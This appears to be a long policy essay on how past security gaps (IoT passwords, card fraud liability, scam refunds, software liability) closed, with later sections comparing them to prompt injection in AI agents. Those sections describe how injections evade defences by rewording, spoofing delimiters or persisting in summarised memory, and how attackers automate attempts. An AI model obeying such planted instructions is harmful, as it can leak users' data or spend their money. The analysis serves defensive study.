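The largest device botnets on record appeared after the British law. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four of them, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had taken over more than three million devices, including video recorders, cameras and routers, according to SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that some of their attacks reached about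 30 terabits per second. That is about 48 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs.

The three million is a running total for four botnets, while Mirai's peak of 600,000 counts devices infected at once, so the two figures don't show that the problem grew fivefold. A running total can be much larger than a peak. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million internet addresses in seven months, mainly because home connections keep changing address. The size of the attacks is a sounder comparison, though faster home broadband must explain part of the increase.

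These botnets don't show that the laws failed, either. The laws covered only new products in a few places, while criminals recruit devices everywhere. Criminals had also moved beyond guessing passwords. Kimwolf infected devices inside home networks, where the router had previously shielded them, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Antonakakis and colleagues had predicted in 2017 that attackers would turn to software flaws once passwords improved. The Cyber Resilience Act's update rules therefore suit the attacks of 2026 better than the British law does, since that law dealt best with the attack of 2016.

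The owners still bore little of the harm. Criminals used the four botnets to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks and often demanded money to stop. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

Police can cut a botnet off from the people who control it, but the devices stay vulnerable, and another group can recruit them. Evidence on the effect of the March operation is mixed. By September 2026 attacks seemed to be fewer but more intense (Woollacott, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, 2026). But Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted 18.2 million attacks of one broad type, known as network-layer attacks, from July to September, an increase of 38% (The Hacker News, *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%*, 2026). Criminals also use hijacked cloud servers, so neither trend reliably measures how secure home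 devices are.

### Devices that stay in use

If people keep a router for eight years and replace it at a steady rate across the country, only about a third of the routers in British homes by December 2026 would have been sold since the law took effect. Even perfect compliance would not have changed the other two thirds, because they were sold earlier.

Attackers still target old flaws in connected devices. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving its customers' connected devices in the year to August 2026. Some were attempts to use a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers, probably by criminals scanning for any that remained. Mirai, by then ten years old, made up 92.9% of the distinct malware files. That share overstates its dominance, because anyone can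 produce a new file by slightly altering the published code. The security company Fortinet (2026) discovered a botnet that reuses Mirai's code and attacks flaws catalogued between 2007 and 2025.

Owners cannot fix a device if its maker has stopped issuing updates, and many don't know that they should replace it. A family with nine connected devices is unlikely to keep a list of them, and even large organisations struggle to do so. American government agencies had until September 2024 to list their networked devices. Two years later, only seven of the 22 agencies that auditors checked had met all the requirements for those lists (GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026)).

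Internet providers are better placed to help, as they were with Mirai, because they can see unusual traffic and contact the customer. The British and European product laws apply to the companies that make and sell devices, so they don't require internet providers to do this.

### The lags

The warning lag starts with Carna in 2012, and the harm lag starts with the attack on Dyn in October 2016. Routers were in mass use by 2012, so the security gap is at least as long as the warning lag. The warning lag could arguably start in 2009, when a worm called psyb0t was already guessing router passwords.

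| Secure default | Warning lag | Harm lag |
|---|---|---|
| New devices in California (2020) | 8 years | 3 years |
| New devices in the United Kingdom (2024) | 12 years | 7.5 years |
| New devices in the EU, with guaranteed updates (2027) | 15 years, if on time | 11 years, if on time |
| Most devices in use | 14 years so far | 10 years so far |

California took only three years, but its law applies in one state and mainly addresses one weakness. The last row best fits the definition of a secure default because it counts the devices people actually have.

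Regulation probably improved new products. Makers had kept using default passwords through Carna and the TRENDnet case, and a company that sells worldwide has good reason to drop them everywhere once a few large markets forbid them. It is too early to judge whether the laws have reduced attacks, and it will be for some time. A camera that goes on the EU market in November 2027 can still come without a guaranteed period of updates, and it may well be running in the mid-2030s.

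## Did making someone pay for losses improve security?

Making a company pay for losses usually improved security when that company could also prevent them. Counterfeit card fraud in American shops fell by more than half after the card networks began charging the losses to whichever company had not adopted chips. Scam payments in Britain fell by about a fifth after banks had to start refunding victims. In both cases, some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments the new rules did not cover.

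Rules like these, called liability shifts, move the cost of a loss from one party to another, usually to the one better able to prevent it. Payment cards are the clearest test because banks record most fraud and the rules on who pays for it have changed several times.

### The $50 limit

In October 1970 Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act to limit what Americans could lose to credit card fraud. Under the amendment, which is still in the U.S. Code, a cardholder owes at most $50 for purchases a thief makes before the cardholder reports the card missing, and nothing for later ones. In a dispute, the card issuer has to prove that the cardholder authorised the purchase.

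The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and cash machines, and Regulation E sets out the details. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that the limit on a customer's losses depends on how quickly they report a problem. Someone who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the customer still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, they can lose everything the thief takes from then on.

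The bank can't charge customers more for being careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. Under the rule, they pay more only if they are slow to report the problem. That seems sensible, because a bank can make its cards harder to misuse, but it often needs the customer to point out a purchase they didn't make.

When shops opened on the web in the 1990s, customers couldn't tell which ones would keep a card number safe, but they had little to lose if they paid by credit card. American Express advised people to pay that way online because the law generally limited their loss to $50, according to Entrepreneur's *Shop 'Til You Drop* (1999). Amazon promised to cover that $50, according to a copy of its guarantee on JungleShop's *Secure Shopping* page.

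The limit let Americans use an insecure system without risking much of their own money, and it left the companies that ran the system with most of the losses. Some customers were still nervous, and Amazon let them enter only the last five digits of their card number and give the rest by phone. It is hard to say how much online shopping the limit made possible, since people in countries with weaker protection started shopping online too.

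### Cash machines in two countries

In the early 1990s, American and British banks treated customers very differently when they disputed a cash withdrawal. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) reports that American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. That rule followed a case in which Dorothy Judd denied making withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. The judge ruled that Citibank could not rely on the claim that its systems were infallible, because that placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer.

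British banks claimed that their systems were infallible. When customers complained, the banks said the customers were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. When a police constable complained about six withdrawals totalling £460, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. He was convicted, but won his appeal in 1996.

The banks also lost information about fraud by turning complaints away, and dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two in three million withdrawals. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, that estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson guessed the true figure was about one in 10,000.

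False refund claims cost the average bank in the United States only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers said that refunds would bring a huge number of them.

Anderson wrote in 2001 that American banks, which were liable for losses, had suffered much less fraud than British banks while spending less on security. His earlier paper, *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), found that British banks protected PINs with special hardware, while most American banks used ordinary software. He concluded that British banks bought the hardware largely so they could point to it when fighting customers' claims. In cities where fraud was common, American banks installed cameras at cash machines, which helped settle disputes.

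Anderson was an expert witness for the customers suing British banks, and he relied more on interviews and court cases than on comparable fraud figures. The two countries also differed in other ways, so his comparison is better evidence of how denying responsibility for losses makes a bank careless than of how much fraud results.

### Chips in American cards

A magnetic stripe gives a shop the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a one-time code for each purchase, but this protection works only if the bank issues a card with a chip and the shop buys a terminal that reads it. Banks usually paid for counterfeit fraud in American shops, so the shops had little reason to buy new terminals.

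Visa set out a plan for the switch in 2011, and the main card networks changed their rules on 1 October 2015. A shop that could read only stripes would now generally bear the loss if a criminal used a copy of a chip card there. The bank would generally bear the loss if it had not issued a chip card. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* (2017) describes this as placing liability on the party that has not adopted chips. The networks could change the rules through their contracts, without a new law.

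The number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019. According to Visa (2019), counterfeit fraud fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at shops that had upgraded, and by 62% across all shops. Visa had an interest in showing that its plan had worked, but one would expect a fall of that size from a technology that makes cards so hard to copy.

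Some criminals probably moved to shops that still used magnetic stripes. PYMNTS's *Visa Finds Counterfeit Fraud Is Down 52 Percent* (2017) reports that early in the switch to chips, counterfeit fraud fell by 52% at shops with chip terminals but by only 14% overall. The upgraded shops handled 49% of payments. If they had accounted for about half the fraud before upgrading, and fraud elsewhere had stayed the same, overall fraud should have fallen by about 25%.

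Criminals could also use stolen card numbers online, where a chip doesn't help. The Federal Reserve estimates that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud rose. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chips did not cause all of the increase. But something similar had happened abroad. Consult Hyperion (2007), a payments consultancy, relayed a complaint that chip cards were making little difference overall because fraud was moving to remote payments.

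The shift also made some shops pay for fraud that occurred during delays they couldn't control. In March 2016, four out of five merchants had not turned on their chip readers, mainly because they were waiting for certification that banks required, according to *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year*. Some sued, saying their fraud bills had risen sharply while they waited. That July, Visa temporarily stopped banks from passing counterfeit losses of less than $25 on to merchants.

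The United States made this change about ten years after Europe, where the networks shifted liability in 2005. French banks had put chips in all their cards by the early 1990s. American banks had long been paying for most counterfeit fraud in shops, but they seem to have found that cheaper than replacing hundreds of millions of cards. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent losses only when prevention costs less than the losses. Replacing the cards probably looked more worthwhile after late 2013, when thieves stole the details of about 40 million cards from the retailer Target.

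Criminals were already forging cards when Anderson wrote about cash machines in 1993, and most American shops did not accept chips until sometime between 2017 and 2019, so the warning lag was at least 24 years. The harm lag, counted from the 2004 break-in at CardSystems, was 13 to 15 years. These lags are about as long as those for macros and the web, but cardholders' losses were limited the whole time.

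### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

The card rules cover payments that the customer did not authorise. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, for example by posing as the victim's bank. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. (A later section takes up which side of this line an agent's payments fall on.)

Before October 2024, many large banks refunded some victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 they returned 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% for most firms that hadn't signed. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's bank and the recipient's bank each paying half. Previously, the bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing, although it was often the only one that could see money arriving from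 several victims.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with 2023. The value of scam payments was lower by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Every firm came under the rule at once, so Frontier had no control group. It found that firms with the worst records improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam payments cut them by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut them by more than 23%.

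That pattern fits the theory, because the worst firms had the most to lose from the new rule. Part of it may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next. But firms told Frontier that the rule had made them invest more in preventing scams, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 94%.

In this case too, some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Scam payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Counting only the measured fall in fraud, the benefits exceeded the firms' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. When Frontier Economics also counted an expected fall in scams that victims report late, and attributed the whole rise in foreign scams to the rule, the result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is better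 than that, because scams would probably have increased without the rule.

As with American cash machines, there is little sign that refunds made people careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Firms told Frontier that it was hard to reject claims on this ground, so the figure may understate carelessness. But only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so most could not have been relying on it for a refund.

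### The card industry's own rules

In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks combined their security requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Among other things, it requires companies that handle card data to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks and forbids them to keep the three-digit security code after a purchase. The networks enforce the standard through contracts with banks, which have contracts with shops. A shop that breaks the rules can be fined or lose the ability to take cards.

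This is private regulation. It reached shops in many countries without any parliament voting on it, and the networks can update it faster than most governments can change a law. MacCarthy, a former Visa executive, argues that governments do harm when they write particular security practices into law, but can help an industry coordinate. Minnesota, by contrast, wrote detailed requirements for card data into state law.

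It is hard to tell how much the standard has reduced theft. Assessors certified the payment processor Heartland as compliant in 2008, the same year intruders stole the details of about 130 million cards from it. Visa later said that no breached company had been compliant at the time of its breach, but this does not show that the standard works, because investigators who look for violations only after a theft will nearly always find some.

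The law had already moved most losses from cardholders to companies in the card system, so those companies were mostly protecting their own money with private rules. Other industries may lack this advantage.

### Making companies admit to breaches

Poor security can also damage a company's reputation if the public finds out. California's SB 1386, in force since July 2003, requires companies to tell residents when an intruder may have obtained certain unencrypted personal data. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians to say that criminals had obtained their information. After an outcry, it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere. Every state had a similar law by 2018.

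These laws are supposed to work in two ways. Customers who receive a notice can watch their accounts, and companies have a reason to avoid sending notices, which are expensive and embarrassing.

States passed data breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using reports of identity theft to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. After allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average.

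The true effect could be larger than estimated, because a notice may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, and because companies often notify customers nationwide, which also helps people in states without a law. But the estimate is not very stable. An earlier draft, with data up to 2007, found a fall of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled". It is hard to settle partly because the laws vary in who must receive a notice and who can sue, as Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* points out.

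A year before Britain's refund rule for scams, the regulator began publishing how well the largest banks dealt with scams. Frontier found little evidence that customers switched banks because of these figures, or that the figures directly changed what banks did to prevent fraud. Having to pay refunds affected firms much more than the published figures, which they used mainly to compare themselves with competitors.

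### Why software makers did not pay

Software makers have mostly avoided paying for losses caused by their products, for reasons that reinforce one another. The first is that their licences limit what customers can claim. In 1993 a construction company, M.A. Mortenson, used a program made by Timberline to prepare a bid, and a bug that Timberline already knew about made the bid about $1.95 million too low. But in 2000 Washington State's highest court upheld a licence term that limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the software.

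People who never agreed to a licence could try suing for negligence instead. But American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, partly because they fear that one mistake could lead to an almost unlimited number of claims. A homeowner may be able to sue if faulty software makes a heater set fire to the kitchen, but a business usually can't recover the sales it loses when a flaw in a word processor lets a virus shut it down for a week.

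A victim who gets past both obstacles still has to prove what caused the loss. A stolen card number could have come from any of dozens of shops, and a security flaw leads to damage only when a criminal exploits it. Anderson observed in a dispute over cash withdrawals that the customer could not be expected to know whether the fault was in the card, the reader, the network or the bank's own procedures. Software companies could make proving the cause even harder. Many charged a large fee to install upgrades, and customers who saved money by installing them themselves lost much of their ability to sue if something went wrong.

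The Electronic Fund Transfer Act removes all these obstacles for bank customers. A bank cannot use a contract to take away customers' rights, and customers can recover purely financial losses and do not have to find the fault. American lawmakers never gave users of ordinary software similar protection.

### The case against liability

Payments show little sign of liability holding back useful products, although critics worry about this and full liability can have that effect in the simple release model described earlier. Credit cards became part of everyday life under the $50 limit, and Faster Payments, the British system that most scam victims use, has kept growing since the refund rule began.

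But payment companies could cover losses more easily than many software makers would. They charge a fee on most card purchases, so they can spread fraud losses across millions of customers, which a volunteer who gives a program away cannot do. A bank's loss on a payment is also usually no larger than the payment itself, whereas one software flaw can shut down thousands of businesses.

The burden can also fall hardest on small companies. Refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue at most of the British payment firms Frontier examined, but rose by 2.6% at one. Frontier found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, but one year is too short to show whether the rule will discourage new ones.

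Exempting small firms would help them compete, but criminals would then know to send victims' money to accounts at those firms. Before the rule, the firms with the highest scam rates tended to be those that had not signed the voluntary code. A limit on the amount per claim seems safer. The £85,000 limit fully covers more than 99% of eligible claims, while capping what a small firm must refund if someone loses their life savings.

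## What closed the earlier gaps, and does the same apply to AI agents?

Most of the earlier gaps narrowed when a few powerful companies changed a default, usually after losses, legal rules or customer pressure gave them a reason. The same could happen with agents, and their makers can update them much faster than Microsoft could update Word in the 1990s. But engineers already knew how to stop macro viruses and counterfeit cards, and nobody has a comparable fix for prompt injection.

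### Five weaknesses compared

| Weakness | First demonstration | Mass use | First large loss | Secure default | Warning lag | Harm lag | What did most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word macros | 1995 | By 1995 | 1999 | 2022 | 27 years | 23 years | Microsoft, after its customers' losses grew |
| Unencrypted web traffic | 1994 | About 1996 | None clear | 2017 or 2026 | 23 or 32 years | Unknown | Browser makers and free certificates |
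| Website injection (SQL) | 1998 | About 1996 | 2004 | None | Nearly 28 years so far | 22 years so far | Safer web frameworks |
| Device passwords | 2012 | By 2012 | 2016 | 2024, for new British devices | 12 years | 7.5 years | Regulation |
| Counterfeit cards (US) | By 1993 | Before 1993 | 2004 | 2017–2019 | At least 24 years | 13–15 years | Liability shift |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | Autumn 2026 at the latest | None yet | None | 4 years so far | Not started | Open |

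Some of these entries are judgement calls. Web encryption has two end dates, one for when it covered most desktop browsing and one for when Chrome made it the default. The password gap is still open for most devices in use. The harm lag in two rows is measured from the same break-in, at CardSystems in 2004, because the intruder used SQL injection to steal card data.

The entry for SQL injection may be too harsh. David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. MITRE ranks the flaw high, but that fits his account if most websites became reasonably safe some years ago while many neglected ones did not.

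The lag was 32 years for a weakness demonstrated in 1994 and 12 years for one demonstrated in 2012. Lags would look shorter for newer weaknesses even if nothing had improved, because a weakness first demonstrated in 2012 could have a lag of at most 14 years by 2026.

Agents have gone four years without a large loss since people first demonstrated their weaknesses, which is no sign that they are unusually safe. The table shows that macros went three and a half years from the first demonstration to the first large loss, and device passwords went about four. Word and home routers were also already in mass use when people first demonstrated their weaknesses, while Muse has had millions of users for only about two months.

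### What made companies act

Most of the 27-year delay with macros came before Microsoft decided to change the default, and the rollout took 11 months.

Google moved at a similar speed once it had decided. In October 2025, it gave a year's notice that Chrome would ask users before opening public sites without HTTPS (Google, 2025). It planned to start in April 2026 with people who had switched on extra protection, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*, and to extend the change to everyone in October 2026, according to DeBlasio and colleagues. The long notice may have helped. Microsoft began its rollout about two months after announcing it, and complaints forced it to pause.

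Change took longer when many companies had to take part. Most American shops accepted chip cards six to eight years after Visa set out its plan, and the British government took six years to get from a voluntary code for devices to a law in force.

A company closes a gap by changing the default, but it needs a reason to do so. Liability has the best record of providing one. Counterfeit fraud and scam payments fell measurably after the rules on who paid for them changed. But lawmakers and courts have barely tried liability with software, where losses are harder to trace.

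Pressure from large customers probably comes second. It seems to have influenced Microsoft in 2022 and, through Chrome's warning label, many website owners. The pressure is strongest when customers can leave, which few Word users could do.

Regulation was the third most important factor overall, but it did the most to secure connected devices, whose buyers had little reason to complain. Its main drawback was that device laws came late and left old products in use.

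Publicity, such as breach notices and published scam figures, had smaller effects. The order is tentative because five cases are too few to rank these forces precisely, and the forces often worked together.

None of the five gaps closed because private buyers switched to a safer product. Advice and warnings were little more effective, since users have to make the same choice every time a warning appears, usually while they are trying to do something else. Dustin Childs, who works on a programme that buys reports of security flaws, told TechTarget that history shows users will click on any warning.

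### Do investors and buyers reward security?

Consumer choice may have failed only because buyers could not see which products were secure. Investors have more money at stake and more time to study a company. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested their reaction in a 2007 paper, *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They examined nearly 150 announcements of flaws in the products of listed software companies. For each one, they estimated how far the company's share price had departed from its usual relationship with the market:

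abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. The values α and β come from earlier trading and describe how the share normally moves with the market. If a share that usually matches the market falls 0.1% on a day the market rises 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.6%.

Telang and Wattal found an average abnormal return of about −0.6%, or a loss of about $860 million per announcement. These figures imply an average company value of more than $140 billion, so very large companies such as Microsoft probably dominate the result. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe or the company had no patch ready. Small companies and those with strong competitors also lost more.

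For a large company, $860 million would pay for a lot of security work. But a share price can easily move 0.6% in a day for no clear reason, and the study measured the first reaction, which may not have lasted. Microsoft continued to let users run macros with one or two clicks for another 15 years after the paper appeared.

Investors seem to react more strongly when a company is breached than when a flaw is disclosed in a vendor's software. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan estimated in 2004 that companies with a serious breach lost 2.1% of their market value within two days, although Goel and Shawky put the loss at about 1% in 2009. These studies used different samples from Telang and Wattal's, but their results fit the legal position, in which the victim of an attack usually pays more than the maker of the flawed software.

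Share prices will probably put even less pressure on the makers of agents. Investors have been able to read about prompt injection since 2022, so they learn little from another demonstration. Muse is also just one of Meta's many products, and OpenClaw has no shares for investors to sell.

The nearest evidence on shoppers comes from experiments with security labels. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 2,918 people in the UK to make imaginary purchases of cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearable devices. The products differed in price and features, and some had a label. Premium features multiplied the odds that someone would choose a device by about 12 on average, compared with 3.6 for a top security grade of "A" and 5.2 for a label promising a long period of updates and no data sharing.

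However, a label disclosing that a device would get updates for only a short period and would share personal data also doubled the odds that people would choose it, compared with no label. Many participants apparently took any label as a good sign. Only the lowest grade, "G", made people less likely to choose a device, and that effect was small.

People also spend imaginary money easily. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to avoid this by telling 180 Americans that their choices would decide which discount coupon they received for a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. For example, they might choose between $15 off a speaker with automatic security updates and $35 off one with no updates, as Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) explains. (The devices did not exist, and the researchers paid everyone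 in cash afterwards.)

Participants valued automatic updates at about $12 more than no updates, and a password they could change at about $13 more than no access control. Later, 50 of them compared complete labels covering both security and privacy. They would pay about $34 more for a speaker with the best label, and about $23 less for one with the worst, than for one with no information.

The last result helps to explain why a voluntary label does not expose bad products. A company with poor security earns more by saying nothing. Participants assumed that an unlabelled device was about as safe as the others on the market, although a missing label could be a bad sign, since a company with good security would want to advertise it. *Security Update Labels* (2019), which included a study of more than 1,400 people, proposed mandatory labels that state when a maker does not guarantee updates.

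These experiments probably overstate the effect labels would have in a shop. In the second stage, Emami-Naeini and colleagues kept only people who understood every term on the labels. In the first stage, 60% of the definitions people gave for "no access control" were wrong, and nearly everyone who got it wrong thought it meant that the manufacturer could not control the device.

An agent would be harder to label than a camera. A camera maker can promise updates until 2030 and keep that promise, but an agent's resistance to attack may change with each new model, and tests of the same agent can give very different results. A label could more usefully state what the agent can do without asking, such as send mail to a new address or spend money.

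### The App Store

The five weaknesses in the table are famous because they did so much damage. People tend to leave products that were safe from the start out of histories like this one. Suppose companies secured five of ten new technologies within a year and took 25 years to secure the rest. Someone who remembered only the slow five would expect a wait of 25 years, although the average for all ten would be about 13.

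Such a list leaves out cases like Apple's App Store. When the store opened in July 2008, Apple reviewed every app before publishing it and required developers to sign their code. The iPhone also ran each app in a sandbox that kept it away from other apps' data. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, had written in October 2007 that the company was attempting "two diametrically opposed things at once": giving developers an open platform and protecting users from malware.

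The protections had gaps. In 2012, after it emerged that apps could copy a user's whole address book without asking, Apple added a permission request. In 2015, malicious code passed App Store review inside ordinary apps whose developers had used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools. But no equivalent of Melissa has spread through the App Store. A 2009 iPhone worm got in with a default password, but it could infect only phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions.

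App review seems to have added some protection beyond sandboxing. Google opened its Android store the same year, and its apps were also sandboxed, but Google had much lighter checks on what developers could publish. In March 2011 it had to remove more than 50 malicious apps from the store and delete them remotely from people's phones.

This security had several drawbacks for Apple's customers and developers. For the first year of iPhone sales, before the App Store opened, people could not install other companies' apps without bypassing Apple's restrictions. Apps could do very little in the background until 2010. Apple kept 30% of the price of each paid app and could reject apps that competed with its own services. It refused to approve Google's calling app, Google Voice, in 2009. Apple allowed no other official app stores on the iPhone until 2024, when an EU law forced it to allow them in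 Europe.

The App Store is evidence that a company can release a popular product with strong security from the start. But Apple had unusual advantages. Its rules didn't break any existing apps, whereas restricting macros and add-ons would have broken tools that offices had relied on for years. Apple also made both the phone and its operating system, and the control that protected users brought in a lot of money.

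Agents are new too, so their makers could have done something similar. But the iPhone's sandbox protected people by keeping apps apart, while an agent is useful because it moves information between apps. An agent that could read mail but never use anything from it elsewhere would be much safer, but it couldn't put a flight from a confirmation email into a calendar. Meta's virtual machines keep one user's data away from another's, but they cannot keep a person's mail entirely separate from their shopping if the same agent handles both.

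### What could make the gap longer

With macros, web traffic, passwords and cards, the main problem was getting people to adopt a fix that already worked. Agents have that problem too, but a fix for prompt injection must first be found. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security non-profit OWASP, still called it an unsolved architectural problem in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

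An agent can have secure defaults even if its model can be fooled. Engineers already know how to limit what a misled agent can do, though these limits make it somewhat less useful. The problem is therefore more like the one Microsoft had with macros than the lack of a complete fix suggests.

Prompt injections are written in ordinary language, which makes them harder to recognise than viruses. Once a scanner's maker had identified a macro virus, the scanner could look for its code, but attackers can reword or translate a prompt injection without changing its meaning. In an essay that Willison (2025) quoted, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that each proposed barrier gives attackers something new to exploit. If developers mark the start and end of outside text, attackers can include the same marks. If the model ranks instructions by importance,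 attackers can claim that theirs come first.

Schneier and Raghavan add that using separate models doubles the "attack surface", the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. That seems too sweeping, because the second model in CaMeL has no tools, so an attacker who fools it can do less than one who fools an ordinary agent.

Their point about memory is stronger. If an agent summarises a conversation that contains a planted instruction, the summary may keep the instruction. Clearing the memory removes the instruction along with everything useful the agent has learned. An office with a macro virus could remove the virus from its documents and keep the text, but an agent's owner may not be able to tell which memories an attacker has altered.

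Agents also have wider access than a Word macro did in 1999, when few people kept their bank accounts, medical records and years of private messages within reach of one program. Each successful attack therefore does more damage. That could also shorten the gap, because large losses finally made companies act in several of the earlier cases.

Automation lets attackers try many more variations, as OpenAI's automated attacker did. Repeated attempts are a much bigger problem for agents than for chip cards, because an attacker who tries a thousand prompts may find one that works and reuse it on other people, while failing repeatedly to copy a chip brings a criminal no closer to succeeding.

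### What could make it shorter

Only a few companies run the most widely used agents, and these companies can change their agents centrally, sometimes within a day. By contrast, the owner of an old router may never install an update, even if the maker issues one.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because distributing the fix accounted for little of the delay with macros. Microsoft was also a single company with a dominant product. If Meta could switch on a strict default tomorrow but expected users to leave for a less strict competitor, it would have much the same reason to wait as Microsoft did.

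Central operation also helps makers notice attacks. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries to get an attack right. A company that sees the same odd request fail for hundreds of users can block it before it succeeds. Microsoft could not have done this in 1999, when most copies of Word sent it no such information. Logging does reduce users' privacy, since the most useful logs may include the full text an agent reads and writes.

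AI can also help makers find flaws before criminals do. This should work well for ordinary programming errors, such as the ones NebuSec combined to take over Muse's virtual machine, because programmers can fix them once they are found. It should help less with prompt injection, because training a model against one attack may not stop the next. Attackers can use the same tools, so the advantage goes to whoever acts first, which is more likely to be Meta or OpenAI than a volunteer project whose users have to install each update.

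Regulators may also be quicker this time, since Britain and the EU have already passed laws on the security of connected products. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will have taken more than five years from proposal to full effect. If the European Commission proposed a new law for agents today and it took as long, it would apply in full in early 2032, more than nine years after Goodside's first demonstrations.

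These differences make a 27-year delay look unlikely for agents, because makers can act within days and the possible losses are large. But they give us much less reason to expect a secure default soon. The few powerful companies that could set one do not yet bear most of the losses, and there have been no large losses to change their minds.

### Where specialists disagree

Schneier and Raghavan are among the most pessimistic. Evron reports in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* that they describe a "trilemma": an agent can have any two of the qualities fast, smart and secure. They also think makers have to build integrity into an agent from the start and cannot add it later. If so, companies would have to replace today's agents with a different design, as websites replaced Flash. Schneier makes the same point about language models in general in the title of *We Are Still Unable to Secure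 LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025).

The trilemma is a useful warning, but it is not a proof and does not show how much speed or ability an agent has to give up. Many people would accept CaMeL's modest loss of usefulness in an agent that handles their bank account.

Willison is pessimistic about the models but somewhat more hopeful about products. An agent that lacks one part of his lethal trifecta should be fairly safe from data theft. The App Store supports his view that restrictions protect people better than education does. But the maker has to impose the restrictions, since few users will work out which combinations of connectors are dangerous.

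Rehberger is more worried about organisations, which he fears will take a lack of disasters as proof of safety. He also co-wrote a paper with researchers from Google, Meta and several universities (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) that links many of agents' security problems to their constant contact with other companies' servers. That suggests putting controls on the agent's connections to outside systems, which a maker can do without waiting for a better model.

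David C fears that agents will repeat the history of SQL injection, and that companies will add language models to most of their products and then suffer a wave of breaches. The comparison accurately describes how companies behave, but it is less reliable for predicting whether agents will become secure, because the websites that became safe did so by adopting a fix that agents do not have.

The makers of AI agents are the main group who expect ordinary engineering to be enough. They rarely promise to eliminate prompt injection, but they expect several imperfect defences to keep losses tolerable. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the plan Google published in June 2025 has five layers: classifiers, extra security reminders for the model, removal of suspicious links, confirmation requests and notices to users.

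Payment cards are the best historical support for this position. People use cards with little fear because someone else usually pays for the fraud. An agent that occasionally bought the wrong thing could be acceptable if someone else covered the loss. The argument is much weaker for private information, because nobody can undo a leak.

The card system also settled who would pay for losses, which the makers of agents have not done. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of developers, the companies that offer agents, outside services, toolmakers and users. Each can help, and no single company can secure every service an agent touches. But many parties also shared responsibility for website security, and there is still no secure default against SQL injection.

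## What do the law and the courts require of agent makers now?

From 9 December 2026, a company that sells an agent in the European Union may have to compensate people for private files the agent destroys, even if the company was not careless. The same rules do not cover stolen money or leaked secrets. Americans have fewer rights against the makers of agents. No American court seems to have decided whether a bank must refund a payment that a hijacked agent made.

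### Europe's new liability rules

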